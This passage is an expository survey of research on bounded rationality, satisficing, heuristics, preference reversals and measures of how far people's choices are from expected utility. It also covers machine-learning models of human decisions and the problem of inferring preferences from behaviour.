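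In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) recorded part of this search in an experiment. Students at New York University chose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. Since more money is better, picking anything but the largest amount was a mistake. In one version, 22 students could take as long as they liked. They missed the largest amount 38% of the time, which lost them an average of $3.12 per round.

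In another version, 76 students could change their selection whenever they liked during a round of up to two minutes. If the round counted for payment, they received whatever they had selected at a random moment, and they learned only afterwards which moment it was. This gave them a reason to keep their selection on the best amount they had found so far. For almost 70% of the students, more than nine in ten changes fitted a pattern of moving to larger amounts. One would expect this if they worked out one amount at a time and kept the best.

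Caplin and colleagues then estimated how large an amount had to be before students stopped searching. They excluded eight students whose changes were hard to distinguish from random ones.

| Number of options | Missed the largest amount (3 operations) | Stopping level (3 operations) | Missed the largest amount (7 operations) | Stopping level (7 operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | $9.54 | 47% | $6.36 |
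| 20 | 26% | $11.18 | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 38% | $15.54 | 81% | $10.84 |

These levels correctly describe about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the calculations were short and 78% when they were long, compared with 50% if students had decided at random. A fixed search time does not fit the results, because students who found a large amount at once stopped early. Caplin and colleagues also considered whether students had looked at every option but made arithmetic mistakes. Mistakes large enough to explain the results would have led students to switch to smaller amounts much more often than they did.

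The students did not search as a maximiser would. Like a maximiser, they had lower standards when the calculations were longer, because each one took more effort. But their standards also rose with the number of options, which would not affect a maximiser's standard, just as the best standard for the flats is 55.3 however many are left to view. A maximiser would also have lowered her standard during each round, since later discoveries were less likely to count. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students did this, and suggest that the students may have used a rule of thumb that works adequately in many situations.

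In other experiments people have changed their standards when they should not. In *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market* (Brown, Flinn and Schotter, 2011), participants searched for a job in a setting where the best strategy was to keep the same minimum acceptable wage throughout, but they lowered it sharply as time passed. Simon's theory allows standards to fall after disappointment, but it predicts little without a rule for when and how far they fall.

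Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose among different numbers of items under time pressure. People were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and their rule for when to stop looking had features of both optimal search and satisficing. This suggests that people may come close to maximising over the options they look at, but miss better ones they never look at.

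### Deciding on a single cue

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study rules that use very little information. Their best-known rule, take-the-best, is for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. The judge relies on cues, such as whether a city is a capital or has a football team in the top league. She ranks the cues by validity, which is how often a cue points to the right city when the two cities differ on it. She then proceeds as follows:

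1. Look up the most valid cue for both cities.
2. If only one city has the feature, stop and pick that city.
3. If both or neither have it, go to the next most valid cue and repeat.
4. If the cities match on every cue, guess.

Suppose neither city is a capital, only the first has a top football team, and only the second has a university. If football is the more valid cue, the judge picks the first city without checking for a university. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, in benchmark tests, people using the rule would need fewer than three cues on average.

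She loses nothing by ignoring the other cues if each cue outweighs all the later ones together. Suppose the best way to combine three cues is to give them 4, 2 and 1 points. The second and third cues together cannot outweigh the first, so take-the-best always gives the same answer as adding up the points. If the points were 4, 3 and 2, the last two cues together could outweigh the first, and she would sometimes go wrong by stopping early.

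Ignoring cues can improve predictions if the judge has few examples to learn from. The average squared error of a method is its bias squared, plus its variance, plus noise that no method can remove. Bias is how far its predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they change with the examples it learns from. Suppose that with 20 examples, a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, and a formula that weighs every cue has a bias of 1 and a variance of 20. Leaving out the noise, the simple rule's error is 13 and the formula's is 21. With 200 examples, the variances might fall to a tenth of their size, and the formula would then have the smaller error, 3 compared with 9.4. Take-the-best has beaten linear regression, a standard way of weighing cues, at predicting new cases in many data sets, particularly when there were few examples.

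The rule takes more work than it seems to, because the judge first has to learn how valid each cue is and rank the cues. The psychologists Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and their co-authors found that standard machine learning methods, which early comparisons left out, predicted about as well as the rule. They also pointed out that checking few cues saves time only if the mind handles cues one after another. Most of the evidence for the rule's accuracy comes from computer simulations, which don't test whether people use it.

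Take-the-best is also a rule for judging facts. Someone who is paid for correct answers and uses the most accurate rule she can is doing what a maximiser with her information would do. The rule conflicts more directly with expected utility theory if people also use it to choose between options. Suppose a man always takes the flat in the safer street and looks at the rent only when two streets are equally safe. No saving in rent would then make up for even the smallest difference in safety. This breaks the continuity axiom, because he would refuse even a tiny chance of ending up in a slightly less safe street in return for a much lower rent.

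### Deciding how to decide

Finding the best way to think also takes thought. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) gives the example of deciding how much to save for retirement this year. You could use a rule of thumb or build a detailed forecast, so you first have to choose a method. But you also have to choose how to make that choice, and so on without end. If you had to find the best option at each level before moving down to the next, you would never save anything.

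This is a problem for any theory in which people work out how best to use their limited thinking. Resource rationality avoids part of it, because Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have already supplied most of the methods people use. But that does not help much with unfamiliar decisions, for which people may have no practised method.

Some economists have tried to solve the problem mathematically. In 1991 Barton Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, the series of decision problems approaches a limit that includes every option for thinking or acting. One could then say that a rational person takes the best option in this limiting problem. Thorstad objects that the limiting problem no longer looks like one that someone with limited time and memory could face.

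The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that a person should at some point stop deliberating and settle for something satisfactory. Thorstad replies that Elster assumes what he has to prove. A satisficer must still decide what counts as satisfactory, which options to look at first and when to change her standard, and she can deliberate about each decision.

Thorstad starts his own answer with a related puzzle, in which a sensible rule leads to a poor choice. A woman going to a conference decides to book the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room with a generous rewards scheme because it is six miles away, and ends up booking a barely satisfactory room for nearly $150. Her rule ignores rewards and how far a price is below $150, and it does not let a low price make up for an extra mile.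 She would probably change her mind if she saw the two rooms side by side.

Yet the rule may have been the best one for her to use. As with the kettle, careful comparison may take more time than it is worth on average, even if the shortcut left her with a much worse room this time.

Simon held that behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, which suggests that the booking was rational too. Thorstad thinks this view hides real mistakes. He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although the answer is 5. They seem to sense that they might be wrong, since they take longer and feel less confident than on a similar question without the trap. Not checking every quick answer may be a sensible policy, because checking takes effort and most quick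 answers are good enough, but 10 cents is still the wrong answer.

Another way to resolve the puzzle is to lower the standard for actions, so that anything good enough is rational. The philosopher Michael Slote defended such a view with the example of a woman selling her home. She could get a higher price without delay or risk, but she asks for less because the lower price is satisfactory. Thorstad finds it hard to see how this could be rational, since she could at least give the extra money to charity. Unlike the man in Simon's example, she knows the higher price is available.

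Thorstad proposes judging each level separately, by whether the person did what was best at that level. The hotel guest chose the best rule but booked the wrong room. This also removes the regress, because a person does not have to solve every level at once. She faces only the levels at which she can make a choice, probably the first few. At the higher levels it is often best to do nothing, since thinking about how to think about thinking is seldom worth the effort. She does not need to reason her way to a stopping point either. A feeling of doubt, for example, can prompt her to think again.

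This is a good answer to the claim that the idea of the best way to decide makes no sense. One could object that it makes rationality too easy, because someone who stops deliberating at the right moment out of boredom has still done what was best at that level. But Thorstad offers a standard for judging people's methods, not evidence that people meet it. It is also a maximising standard, so he disagrees with Simon about what makes an action rational, though both think people should often satisfice.

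### Preferences that depend on the question

A satisficer may still have stable preferences, even if she doesn't search long enough to satisfy them fully. Psychologists who think people construct preferences deny that people always have stable ones. On their view, the woman may have no preference between two flats until an agent asks which she wants. She then forms one from whatever comes to mind, and a different question could lead her to a different answer.

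The main evidence is preference reversal, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Suppose a woman chooses an 80% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $40. Both bets pay $8 on average. When asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says about $8 for the safer one and about $13 for the riskier one. If each price is the sum she considers exactly as good as the bet, then she prefers the riskier bet, which contradicts her choice.

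One explanation is that she uses a different shortcut for each question. When she chooses, she may look mainly at the chance of winning. When she sets a price, she may start from the prize and lower it to allow for the risk, but not by enough. If she lowers it by 85% of the gap between the prize and the average payoff, she will price the safer bet at 10 − 0.85 × 2 = $8.30 and the long shot at 40 − 0.85 × 32 = $12.80. The long shot gets a higher price only because its prize is further from its average payoff.

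She might instead have stable preferences and be bad at setting prices. We can test this by offering her a choice between each bet and a sure $10, which lies between her two prices. If she takes the $10 over the long shot, then $13 was too high a price, and her choices may all be consistent. If she takes the long shot over the $10 and the $10 over the safer bet, her choices are inconsistent, because she also chose the safer bet over the long shot. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used a test of this kind in 1990 and traced most reversals to people overpricing the long shot. So reversals show that we cannot treat a stated price as a measure of a value the person already had, but most of them do not show that people's choices are inconsistent with one another.

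The wording of a question also affects people's choices, as in the problem of the disease that threatens 600 lives. A formula like prospect theory might explain this by treating lives saved as gains and deaths as losses. But in 1999 Anton Kühberger and his co-authors pooled the results of many such experiments and found that no combination of the quantities in prospect theory and two related theories was enough to account for the effect of wording.

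People also seem to weigh chances differently depending on how they learn about them. Prospect theory's distorted weights come from experiments in which people read the probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the distortion appears to vanish when people learn the odds by drawing samples. Limited sampling weakens this evidence for constructed preferences. Someone who draws 20 times from a gamble with a 1% chance of a large prize has about an 82% chance of never seeing the prize, so she may ignore it because she doesn't know it is there.

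### Circular choices

If people construct a preference for each pair of options, nothing ensures that their preferences will fit together into a ranking. In 1969 Tversky reported experiments in which he led some people to choose in circles. He used gambles that differed only slightly in the chance of winning, so that people might overlook the difference between neighbouring gambles but notice it between the two extremes. One can see how this works with three gambles:

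| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $5.00 | $1.50 |
| B | 33% | $4.50 | $1.49 |
| C | 36% | $4.00 | $1.44 |

Suppose a man choosing between two gambles takes the larger prize if the chances of winning differ by less than five percentage points, and the better chance otherwise. Gamble A has the largest prize and C the smallest, but the chance of winning rises by three points from A to B and by another three from B to C. He chooses A over B and B over C for the larger prize, but C over A because its chance is six points better. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function fits all three.

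His rule is not foolish, because if he cares only about average payoff, he never loses more than about 6 cents by following it, and it saves him from multiplying. Tversky similarly suggested that a method that breaks transitivity may be better once one allows for the effort of comparing options and the errors people make. Circular choices can even be the best policy if the options carry information. For example, an animal looking for food may reasonably change its choice between two foods if the presence of a third is a sign that better food will soon appear.

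In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed Tversky's data and those of later studies. They argued that researchers had often used the wrong test. Because people don't always give the same answer, researchers had looked at which option a person chose more than half the time in each pair. But someone can have consistent preferences at every moment and still appear to go in circles on this test. Suppose a woman's mood changes from day to day, and that each of these rankings holds on a third of days:

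- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

She prefers A to B on two thirds of days, B to C on two thirds, and C to A on two thirds. A researcher who looked only at these majorities would conclude that her preferences are circular, although they are not circular on any single day.

A better test uses the fact that no ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A. At most two of the three can hold on any day, so if she always has some ranking, the rates at which she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A can add up to at most 200%. Hers add up to exactly 200%, so she passes. If a man made each of these choices nine times in ten, his rates would add up to 270%, and no changing mixture of rankings could explain that. Regenwetter and his co-authors found that much of the data from studies designed to produce circular choices was consistent with transitive preferences that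 change in this way.

Their result weakens the case that people break transitivity, but it gives only limited support to the view that people maximise. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice has rates adding up to 150%, so she passes the test. Passing means her choices could have come from some mixture of rankings, but that mixture may change too often to predict her next choice. The test also covers only transitivity, so someone who passes may still break independence.

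### Whether a utility function is a useful description

In 1993 the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend built changing preferences into a theory of how people decide, called decision field theory. In this theory, a person's attention moves between possible outcomes until their preference for one option is strong enough for them to choose it. Suppose a woman must choose between two bets on a match that her team has a 60% chance of winning. Bet A gives her 200 units of utility if the team wins and −200 if it loses. Bet B gives her −500 if the team wins and 500 if it loses. The expected utility of A is 40 and that of B is −100.

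In a simple version of the theory, she imagines one result at a time. When she imagines a win, A looks better by 700, and when she imagines a loss, B does by 700. If she imagines a win 60% of the time and chooses as soon as either bet is ahead, she picks A 60% of the time. If she waits until one bet leads by three results, she picks A about 77% of the time, and if she waits for a lead of ten, about 98%.

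Habit can give one bet a head start. If she starts one step towards B, her chance of picking A falls from 77% to 61% when she needs a lead of three, but only from 98% to 97% when she needs a lead of ten. The theory predicts that people who decide quickly will more often stick with what they are used to. In the full version, early and late thoughts can also count differently, and possible gains and losses can attract more attention as the choice approaches.

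Some critics use models like this to argue against ascribing utility functions to people at all. They accept that an enormously complicated function could, in principle, fit everything a person does. But they argue that she could be described in countless other ways, and that we should prefer a description whose assumptions are less likely to mislead. A utility function suggests stable preferences and leaves out attention, habit and time pressure. The critics consider even decision field theory too simple, because it assumes that an outcome is always worth the same to a person once she gets it.

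Defenders of utility functions reply that economists predict a good deal of behaviour with a very simple model, and that most of the evidence against it comes from artificial laboratory tasks. They think a more complicated theory is worth having only if it predicts better. Simon criticised this kind of argument in his 1978 Nobel lecture. He complained that economists called a theory realistic enough as long as it did not conflict with data on the whole economy, even if it failed badly for individuals. He joked that economists who insisted that businessmen maximise were happy to satisfice when they judged their own theories. The joke does not show that the economists were wrong, since a theory can forecast prices well enough and still predict one person's behaviour poorly.

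Another reply is that decision field theory supports the idea of a utility function. The theory separates how much a person wants each outcome from the shifts of attention that disturb her choice, as if there were a rational agent inside a distracted one. In the example, the longer the woman thinks, the more reliably she picks the bet with the higher expected utility. But this follows from the model's assumptions that her utilities are fixed and that she thinks about each result as often as it is likely to happen. If she dwells on defeat 60% of the time, thinking longer will make her more likely to choose the worse bet.

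The disagreement also depends on what the utility function is for. A model that fits people's choices may be enough for a forecaster, but someone deciding on a person's behalf needs to know what that person wants. The woman with the two bets gives different answers when asked to choose and when asked to name a price. A defender of stable preferences has to say which answer to trust and why, but if she had no preference before she was asked, she isn't reporting one in either answer.

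## How far observed choices are from expected utility

Researchers designed most of the experiments described so far to reveal a particular departure from expected utility. Such experiments can show that people depart from it, but not how far they are from it across a wide range of choices. To measure this, economists and psychologists have given people many varied problems. Some then calculate how much the problems would have to change for a utility function to fit people's answers, and others test how well a utility function predicts them.

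### Afriat's index

The economist Sydney Afriat proposed the most widely used measure in 1972. Suppose a woman has $10 to spend on fruit on each of two occasions. When apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, she buys two apples and four pears. When apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, she buys four apples and two pears. Each time, the basket she didn't choose would have cost only $8, so she seems to prefer each basket to the other. If she always prefers more fruit, no utility function fits both purchases.

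To calculate the index, we reduce her budget for each choice until the conflict disappears. The conflict lasts until we have cut her budgets from $10 to $8, because below $8 she could not have afforded the basket she turned down. Her index is therefore 0.8, whereas someone whose choices never conflict has an index of 1. An index of 0.8 means that, under some utility function, nothing costing less than 80% of what she spent would have been better than what she chose. The index therefore measures how much people lose by choosing inconsistently, rather than how often they do so.

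Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, calculated this index for 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided a budget between points in two accounts, at prices that changed from round to round. A computer then picked one round and one account at random, and the participant received €0.25 for each point in that account. The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove all the conflicts. In an earlier laboratory study at Berkeley, 93 students and staff averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 rounds and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

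Younger, richer and better educated participants had higher consistency scores. Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15% to 19% more wealth on average when the person managing their finances scored one standard deviation higher. This link changed little when they allowed for past income and other differences between households. This suggests that the score reflects something that matters outside the experiment, although it does not prove that inconsistent choices made people poorer.

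The index's full name is the critical cost efficiency index, and economists often interpret the gap between it and 1 as the share of income a person wastes. Echenique (2021) questions this interpretation in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*. In the fruit example, for instance, the woman wasted $2 on the first occasion if she really prefers the second basket, and $2 on the second occasion if she really prefers the first. We cannot tell from her choices which basket she prefers, or whether she has a settled preference at all. Echenique also shows that one person can have less stable preferences than another and still have a higher index. Someone who contradicts herself once, by 20% of her budget, has an index of 0.80, while someone who contradicts herself in every round, but only by 5%, has an index of 0.95.

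A more basic limitation is that the index tests whether choices fit any consistent utility function, not whether they fit expected utility. Someone who puts all his points into the first account in every round has an index of 1, because he acts as if only that account mattered. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so he breaks dominance whenever the first is more expensive, because putting everything into the other would give him the same chance of winning more points. About 2.5% of the Dutch participants nearly always put everything into the same account.

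To allow for dominance, Choi and colleagues paired each choice with its mirror image, which swaps both the prices and the amounts between the accounts. Someone who cares only about payoffs and their chances should be willing to make both choices. If the fruit in the example were points, the woman's two purchases would be mirror images, so the first purchase alone would now give her an index of 0.8. Including the mirror images lowered the Dutch sample's average index from 0.881 to 0.733. People therefore look much further from maximising when the test includes dominance, a requirement that almost nobody would reject.

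### The distance to expected utility

Choices can satisfy dominance, have an index of 1 and still conflict with expected utility. Suppose a woman has 10 to spend on points that cost 1 in the first account and 2 in the second, and she buys eight in the first and one in the second. In another round, she has 15 to spend at prices of 1 and 3, and she buys six and three. She satisfies dominance because she buys more of the cheaper points both times. Her purchases are also consistent with each other, which gives her an index of 1, because the second bundle would have cost 12 in the first round, more than she had. But she spreads her points more evenly when points in the second account become relatively more expensive, and this conflicts with expected utility.

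A cautious expected utility maximiser would not do this. She moves money between the accounts until the last unit of money is equally useful in both, which requires

0.5u′(x₁) / 0.5u′(x₂) = p₁/p₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the points in each account, p₁ and p₂ are their prices, and u′(x) is the utility of slightly more when she already has x. The first purchase implies that an extra point is worth half as much to her when she has eight as when she has one. The second implies that it is worth a third as much when she has six as when she has three. If each extra point is worth no more than the one before, the first ratio cannot be higher than the second, but a half is more than a third.

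Cutting her budgets would not remove this conflict, because it comes from how she responds to relative prices. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, therefore measure how much one would have to change the prices. Their measure, e, is the smallest number for which an expected utility maximiser who dislikes risk could have made all the choices, if she misread each relative price by a factor of at most 1 + e. In the example, she must have read the two price ratios, 1/2 and 1/3, as if they were equal. The smallest errors that allow this satisfy

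(1 + e)² = (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5

so e is about 0.22. Echenique and colleagues prove that one gets the same number by changing the person's beliefs or utilities instead of the prices. In terms of beliefs, the woman acted as if the first account had a 55% chance of paying in one round and a 45% chance in the other, when it was always 50%.

Echenique and colleagues applied the measure to the Dutch data and to two similar surveys of American adults, with 3,724 participants in all. Only five participants made choices that fitted expected utility exactly. The median e in the three surveys was 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The typical participant's choices fit expected utility only if we suppose that, in at least one round, they treated an even chance as if it were between 75% and 79%. Participants with an Afriat index of 1 varied as widely on this measure as everyone else. Many people therefore chose as if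 they had a consistent utility function over the two accounts, but not as if they were maximising expected utility.

Much of the distance between observed choices and expected utility comes from violations of dominance. On average, participants violated it in six to nine of the 25 rounds by putting more points into the more expensive account. These results are strong evidence against the claim that people rarely break the requirements of expected utility theory, at least in a task like this. Echenique and colleagues also simulated participants who chose at random. Real participants' choices were closer to expected utility than completely random choices, but much further from it than random choices that never violated dominance.

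But a person can have a high e and lose little. Suppose a cautious man nearly always splits his points evenly. In one round, when points cost 1 in the first account and 4 in the second, he buys 49 in the first and 50 in the second. Expected utility can explain this only if he misread the relative price by a factor of at least four, so his e is at least 3. Yet swapping the two amounts would have given him the same chances and saved only about 1% of what he spent. One of the American participants chose much like this, with an Afriat index of 1 and a high e.

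The measure may also exaggerate how far people are from being right on average, because it depends on a person's worst errors. Echenique and colleagues tested whether each participant could be an expected utility maximiser who misread prices at random. They allowed large errors, but only ones small enough that she might not notice them. Across the error sizes they allowed, the test rejected this explanation for at most 30% of participants in the Dutch survey and 11% and 21% in the American ones.

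This gives some support to expected utility with random error, but the result depends heavily on how large the errors are allowed to be. To explain a typical participant's choices this way, one has to assume that they misread a relative price by a factor of more than three at least once. Someone who clicks on a graph without paying much attention might make an error that large, but it is less plausible for someone who has looked carefully at the options.

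### How much of the predictable variation a theory captures

A forecaster may not mind if individuals make large errors, provided that a theory predicts what can be predicted. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, set out to measure this. One of their tasks is to predict certainty equivalents, the sure sums that people consider as good as particular lotteries. They compare a theory's error with that of a naive rule, which predicts that people value each lottery at its average payoff, and with the lowest error that anyone could achieve from knowing the lottery alone:

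completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

If the naive rule has an error of 100, the theory 50 and the best possible rule 40, the theory achieves 50 points of the possible 60-point reduction in error, so its completeness is 50/60, or 83%.

Prospect theory does well by this standard and improves on the naive rule by more than expected utility does. The review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that economic models are nearly complete for several data sets, including certainty equivalents for lotteries with two or three outcomes, and for some choices between risky payoffs that depend on two or three equally likely events. It concludes that these models do not miss important regularities in such problems.

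A nearly complete theory may still predict individuals badly. Suppose half of a group value a gamble at $20 and the other half at $40. If we know only the gamble, the prediction with the lowest squared error is $30, which is wrong by $10 for everyone. A theory that also predicts $30 is fully complete for this gamble. So completeness can show that a theory is right about a group on average, but not that it describes each member or that people make few mistakes. Economic models can therefore be nearly complete even though people often contradict themselves.

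Completeness also depends on how researchers treat a theory's adjustable parts. Expected utility theory does not specify how sharply a person's utility function curves, so researchers usually find the curve that fits best and measure its error. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a measure that averages the error over all the predictions a theory makes, weighted by how likely the theory makes each one. If the error in the example is 50 with the best curve but averages 85 over all the curves the theory allows, completeness falls from 83% to 25%. This measure seems fairer for someone who has to make a forecast before seeing any choices. The usual one is better for predicting a group's next choices once its caution has been estimated.

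A very flexible theory may score well on completeness, the usual measure, because it could fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore recommends also reporting restrictiveness, which is how badly a theory fits computer-generated patterns of choice. An ideal theory would fit people's actual choices but not most of the generated ones.

### Learning a theory from 10,000 problems

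Researchers can use a computer to search for the version of each theory that predicts best, instead of testing theories one at a time. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) did this in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. They then trained neural networks, programs that can learn almost any pattern from enough examples, and constrained them to follow rules from existing theories.

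Peterson and colleagues tested four versions of the network on problems not used in training, and counted how often each version predicted which gamble most people would choose. The expected utility version could give the utility function any shape but had to keep the standard formula. The prospect theory version could also distort the probabilities. The third version could value each gamble in any way that did not depend on the other gamble, and the fourth removed that restriction.

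| Model | Correct predictions of the majority choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, with learned utilities and weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.81% |

Expected utility comes fairly close to the best of these models. In 1,000 problems, the unrestricted network would be right about 34 more times than expected utility, and prospect theory only about nine more times. Expected utility is about 90% complete if coin tossing is the baseline and the network is the best possible model. But coin tossing is a very weak baseline, because one gamble is plainly better in many problems and comparing average payoffs alone would often predict the majority choice. Expected utility would score lower if that comparison were the baseline.

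Counting majorities also hides some differences between models, because a model that predicts 51% when the true figure is 95% gets the same score as one that predicts 94%. Peterson and colleagues therefore relied mainly on how far each model's predictions were from the actual percentages. On that measure, allowing the network to value each gamble in any way improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility. Letting the value of each gamble depend on the other gamble brought a still larger improvement.

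That last result is a problem for any theory that assumes a single ranking of gambles, including expected utility. If a gamble's value depends on the alternatives, people have no such ranking. None of 21 other well-known theories, including several in which the alternatives matter, did better than the learned version of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues found similar results when they fitted the models to individual participants, so the pattern does not seem to come only from combining data from people with different tastes.

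The unrestricted network did much better than prospect theory on some groups of problems, including pairs in which every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. This is probably because of how random error is modelled. Suppose one gamble pays $26 or $30 and the other pays $20 or $25, with even chances. The woman whose utility is the square root of the dollars she wins, and whose error scale is 0.5, would choose the worse gamble about 25% of the time, because the difference in expected utility is small. But most people would see at once which is better. How often people make mistakes therefore seems to depend on how hard two options are to compare, as well as on how much is at stake.

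The mixture of theories in the table uses this finding by assigning a fixed chance of error to such easy pairs. For other pairs, it combines two utility functions, only one of which gives extra weight to losses, with two ways of treating probabilities, one accurate and one that gives too much weight to small chances. The weight on each part depends on the properties of both gambles. The mixture predicts almost as well as the unrestricted network and is much easier to understand. It can be read as partial support for the approximate view, since in some problems people treat probabilities as expected utility theory requires, but it also suggests that they do not apply one formula to every choice.

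### Predicting choices in new settings

Friedman wanted a theory that could predict what people would do in new circumstances, but a model that predicts well in one experiment may do badly in another. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) tests for this by fitting models to certainty equivalents from one study and using them to predict those in another. It compares expected utility with one adjustable number for risk aversion, prospect theory with four adjustable numbers, and two machine learning algorithms. The algorithms predicted better within a study, but the economic models were more reliable when applied to a new one.

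The likely reason is that a flexible algorithm learns some patterns peculiar to the people and lotteries in its training data, while an economic model has little room to do so. If a study includes no prizes above $50, an algorithm has no firm basis for predicting how people will value a chance of $500, whereas a utility function with one adjustable number already implies a prediction. That prediction may be wrong, as Rabin's argument about small bets shows, so the economic model's advantage depends on whether its formula stays roughly right outside the range of the data. This is some of the best evidence for using simple economic models in forecasting. It supports prospect theory as well as expected utility, and neither has to describe every individual closely.

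Researchers can also combine the two approaches. In the psychological model BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), people combine a gamble's average payoff with the results of several kinds of mental simulation. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) uses the ideas behind such theories as inputs to a learning algorithm, so that the algorithm does not have to discover them from scratch. Peterson and colleagues found that BEAST predicted better than the other models when there was little data, but worse than the unrestricted network when there was a lot.

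Researchers have since trained models on much broader collections of human choices. To predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, one group fine-tuned a large language model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. The network predicted people's choices more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

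Such models find patterns in people's choices that the standard theories miss, but critics doubt that predicting choices is enough to explain them. A model given a participant's earlier answers may predict the next one just because people repeat themselves. Someone who has chosen the gamble on the left nine times in a row will probably choose it again, whether she is maximising expected utility or wants to finish quickly.

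A model can also predict choices well because it is flexible enough to fit almost any choices. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) compares prospect theory with procedures that use language models and with other learning algorithms, using 4,459 certainty equivalents from 179 people and others generated by a computer. If a procedure learns to predict the generated answers as well as the real ones, its success with the real answers is weak evidence about how they differ from the generated ones. A version of prospect theory with two adjustable parameters predicted the real answers nearly as well as the full version, but ruled out far more of the generated patterns. Its success is therefore better evidence than the full version's that it has captured something about how people value lotteries.

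## Whether departures come from limits or from tastes

A model can predict people's choices well without showing whether they would choose differently if they reasoned better. Suppose a woman says that an even chance of $100 is worth only $25 to her. She may be cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of the dollars she wins. Or she may care only about her average winnings but treat a 50% chance as if it were 25%. If she is misjudging the chance, she would value the gamble at $50 once someone corrected her, but if she is cautious, she has made no mistake and would still value it at $25.

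In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but perfect reasoning, would have chosen differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake, because a mental shortcut can be sensible given the effort it saves.

### The same behaviour, many possible goals

Both explanations of the woman's answer imply that a chance p of X dollars is worth p²X dollars to her, so they make the same predictions about every gamble with a single prize. Their predictions differ for gambles with two prizes. If she is cautious, an even chance of $100 or $25 is worth $56.25 to her. If she treats the 50% chance of $100 as 25%, the gamble is worth $43.75. If she says $43.75, she may be misjudging the chance, or she may know the chance and deliberately give less weight to unlikely improvements, as Buchak thinks a rational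 person can. Both descriptions use the same formula, so no further gamble will show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person as a goal together with a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all her biases. Whatever goal we attribute to her, some planner would turn it into exactly what she does. Watching her for longer doesn't help, since the problem remains even if we know what she would do in every situation.

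When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a goal and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Any pair that fits the woman must reproduce her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Yet the programs for some absurd pairs are hardly any longer, because they only add a short instruction to the program for her behaviour. In one such pair, she wants nothing and would behave as she does whatever her goal was. In another, her only goal is to do exactly what she does, and she pursues it perfectly.

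A sensible account has to say much more, such as how strong each bias is and when it appears. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore think a sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, though they offer good reasons rather than proof. But even a very compact theory of human bias could not be much shorter than the absurd pairs, so simplicity would not clearly favour it.

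They also show that reversing both the goal and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged. A woman who wants money and usually reasons well acts exactly like a woman who wants to lose money and usually does the opposite of what would achieve it. The reversed description is about as long as the original, so we can't use simplicity to decide which is right.

More evidence can help if it concerns how a person reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that she loses only if he holds the last two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. We could tell what she wanted if we could see whether she was relying on the cards or on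 his manner. But to learn this from her brain activity, we would need to know what that activity represents.

We could also watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, but this would tell us what she wants only if we assume she acts sensibly on what she knows. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable thinking. Behaviour alone cannot establish them. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Resource rationality might supply others by treating people's methods as the best for the environment in which they evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would require human goals to roughly match what evolution selects for. We might instead trust what a person chooses after thinking again.

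Experimenters can partly separate limits from tastes by assuming only that people prefer more money to less when nothing else is at stake. Under that assumption, someone who takes the smaller of two certain sums could have chosen better.

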